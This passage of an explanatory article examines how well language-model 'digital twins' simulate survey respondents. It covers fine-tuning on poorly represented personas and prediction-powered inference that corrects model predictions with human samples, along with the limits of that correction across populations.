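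These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose interviews raised accuracy by nine points. The most likely reason is that the tests measured different things. A two-hour conversation about family, work and politics contains a lot of evidence about how someone would answer a survey on the same topics. It contains much less about how they would split money with a stranger, and the interviews did not help with predicting that.

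Wang, Hunt and colleagues used the Twin-2K-500 data to examine 12 classic experiments on judgement and decisions. In each experiment, participants had seen one of two versions of a problem. The researchers measured how much the answers differed between versions, first for people and then for their twins. They also checked whether people who gave unusually high answers had twins that did the same, among those who had seen the same version. The table gives four of the results, with effects in standard deviations.

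| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation between people and their twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

In the framing experiment, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well but contained no information about which people would give unusual answers. Shuffling the twins among participants who saw the same version would have left the predictions just as good. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The twins came from GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was out of date by 2026. In a separate test about attitudes to political parties, the newer GPT-5.4 had an average correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for GPT-4.1 mini.

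### Fine-tuning on the worst cases

Developers can also train a model on real survey answers from the groups it represents worst. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, Antoni Czolgowski and Abel Iyasele tested this with 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, each with a specified sex, age group and level of education. Three models answered one World Values Survey question 100 times as each persona, rating the importance of God in their life from 1 to 10. The researchers measured the Wasserstein distance, scaled from 0 to 1, between the models' answers and those of real people who fitted the description.

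None of the models gave answers closest to those of people in its own country. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B was furthest from people in China, with an average distance of 0.436, because it usually gave high answers while 52 per cent of Chinese respondents chose 1. The Polish model Bielik-11B was furthest from Americans. When it answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 90 per cent of its answers were 5, whereas 37 per cent of the real men in that group chose 10.

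Czolgowski and Iyasele then picked the five personas on which Bielik did worst, all American, and the five on which Qwen did worst, all Chinese. They fine-tuned each model on how people matching its five personas had answered about 200 other questions, none of them about religion. This took less than 15 minutes on one processor. The table shows the average change in distance after fine-tuning, so a negative number is an improvement.

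| Personas | Bielik, trained on five American personas | Qwen, trained on five Chinese personas |
|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American personas | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak personas | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese personas | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Fine-tuning improved Bielik's answers for all five target personas on a question that was not in the training data. The distance for the worst of them, the man who kept answering 5, fell from 0.365 to 0.289. But Bielik's answers got worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese personas, and its five worst personas were now all older Chinese people. The average distance for the Chinese personas rose from 0.173 to about 0.25, roughly where the Slovak average had started. Across all 58 personas outside the training set, the average change was not statistically significant because the Slovak gains offset part of the Chinese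 losses, so checking only that average would have made the fine-tuning look harmless.

The paper suggests that Bielik learned how a certain kind of American responds to surveys, but a shift towards higher answers for nearly everybody is a simpler explanation and fits the side effects better. Such a shift would make Bielik's answers more accurate for religious Americans and Slovaks and less accurate for secular Chinese people. The study used only one question. Testing several, including some where Americans give lower answers than Chinese people, would distinguish the two explanations.

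The training examples may also have limited the repair, because they contained only the group's most common answer to each question. Such examples can change what a persona typically says, but they can't teach the model that 37 per cent of a group say one thing and the rest something else. Qwen's failure is harder to explain. It is a smaller model that started further from its targets. The researchers also suspect that its post-training discourages answers that dismiss religion, but they did not test a base version.

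### Correcting a simulation with human answers

A researcher with a moderate number of real interviews can use them to correct a model instead of retraining it. The method, *prediction-powered inference*, comes from Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), and Wang, Hunt and colleagues apply it to digital twins. The researcher collects model predictions for a large number of people and human answers from a smaller random sample of the same population, for whom the model also makes predictions. The estimate is

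(average prediction) + (average of human answer minus prediction, in the human sample)

In the example, the model predicts 74 per cent "yes" and the people in the sample say yes 50 per cent of the time:

0.74 + (0.50 − 0.74) = 0.50

The model's bias is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, whether it came from the output gap, the training gap or the corpus gap. In this simple case, though, the model contributes nothing, because the human sample alone also gives 0.50.

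Any benefit has to come from greater precision. If 400 people answer a yes-or-no question on which the population is evenly divided, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 0.025. If the model can partly predict who will say yes, the differences between people's answers and its predictions vary less than the answers themselves. The same 400 people therefore give a more precise estimate of the average difference than of the average answer.

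To use this fully, a tuned version of the method multiplies every prediction by a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the standard error as small as possible. If there are many more predictions than human answers, the standard error becomes

(standard error from people alone) × √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers. With ρ at 0.6, the square root is 0.8 and the standard error falls from 0.025 to 0.020. Without the model, the researcher would need 400/0.64, or 625, people to do as well. If the predictions are uncorrelated with people's answers, the best λ is 0, which leaves the estimate from the human sample unchanged.

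Tuning matters when a model is poor. Suppose a model answers yes for a random 74 per cent of people. Without tuning, the standard error would rise to 0.033, so adding the model's answers would be worse than ignoring them.

The next table applies the formula to the correlations that Wang, Hunt and colleagues measured, along with the invented 0.6.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | Standard error | 400 people are worth |
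|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 12 experiments | 0.03 | 0.0250 | 400 people |
| GPT-5.4 on attitudes to parties | 0.22 | 0.0244 | 421 people |
| Best of the 12 experiments | 0.26 | 0.0241 | 429 people |
| Invented example | 0.60 | 0.0200 | 625 people |

Even these small gains depend on the researcher knowing the correlation and having unlimited predictions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues therefore simulated studies that had recruited only 90 per cent of their planned participants, to test whether twins could make up for the missing tenth. That requires a correlation of about 0.32, which none of the 12 experiments reached. At the studies' real sizes, the twins failed to make up for the missing participants in all 500 repetitions of each experiment.

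A correlation of 0.6 is possible for attitudes. Park and colleagues report 0.64 on questions with ordered answers when the predictions draw on both interviews and survey answers. That figure estimates the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers. The formula uses the correlation between the answers themselves, which is usually lower. The predictions also cost money because somebody has to interview the extra people first. Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. If a researcher has only one question, it is cheaper to ask those people directly. The method saves money when the interviews already exist and can be used in many later studies.

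### Why a correction does not travel

The correction is valid only for the population that supplied the human sample. If all 400 people came from community A, 80 per cent of them would say yes and the corrected estimate would be

0.74 + (0.80 − 0.74) = 0.80

This figure is right for A, but 30 points too high for the whole population and 60 points too high for B. A larger sample from A would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure. The same error occurs on a smaller scale if the human sample comes from an online panel whose members differ from people offline.

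A correction based on one election can also fail in the next. GPT-3 underestimated the 2016 Republican share among Argyle and colleagues' survey participants by 4.5 points. For 2020, its estimate was 47.2 per cent, but the correct figure was 41.2. Adding 4.5 points to correct for the 2016 error would have raised the estimate to 51.7 per cent, increasing the error from 6 points to 10.5.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues tried to correct models' predictions about 1,387 Americans using survey answers from a different group. The 1,056 Democrats and Republicans in that group had rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them, which showed how far each side overestimated the other's hostility. With 500 of their answers, the average distance between GPT-5.4's results and theirs fell from 26.5 points to 3.7. But nobody had asked the 1,387 people these questions, so the test can't establish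 whether the corrected predictions are right about them. It shows only that the predictions resemble the first group's answers, which is what the correction was designed to achieve.

Even within the right population, correcting the overall estimate does not correct the estimate for each subgroup. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will supply about 20 of the 400 people, so its correction will have a standard error of about 11 points on an evenly divided question. A model whose answers had a correlation of 0.6 with those of the group's members would reduce this to 9 points. Interviewing 400 of the group's members would reduce it to 2.5 points without any model.
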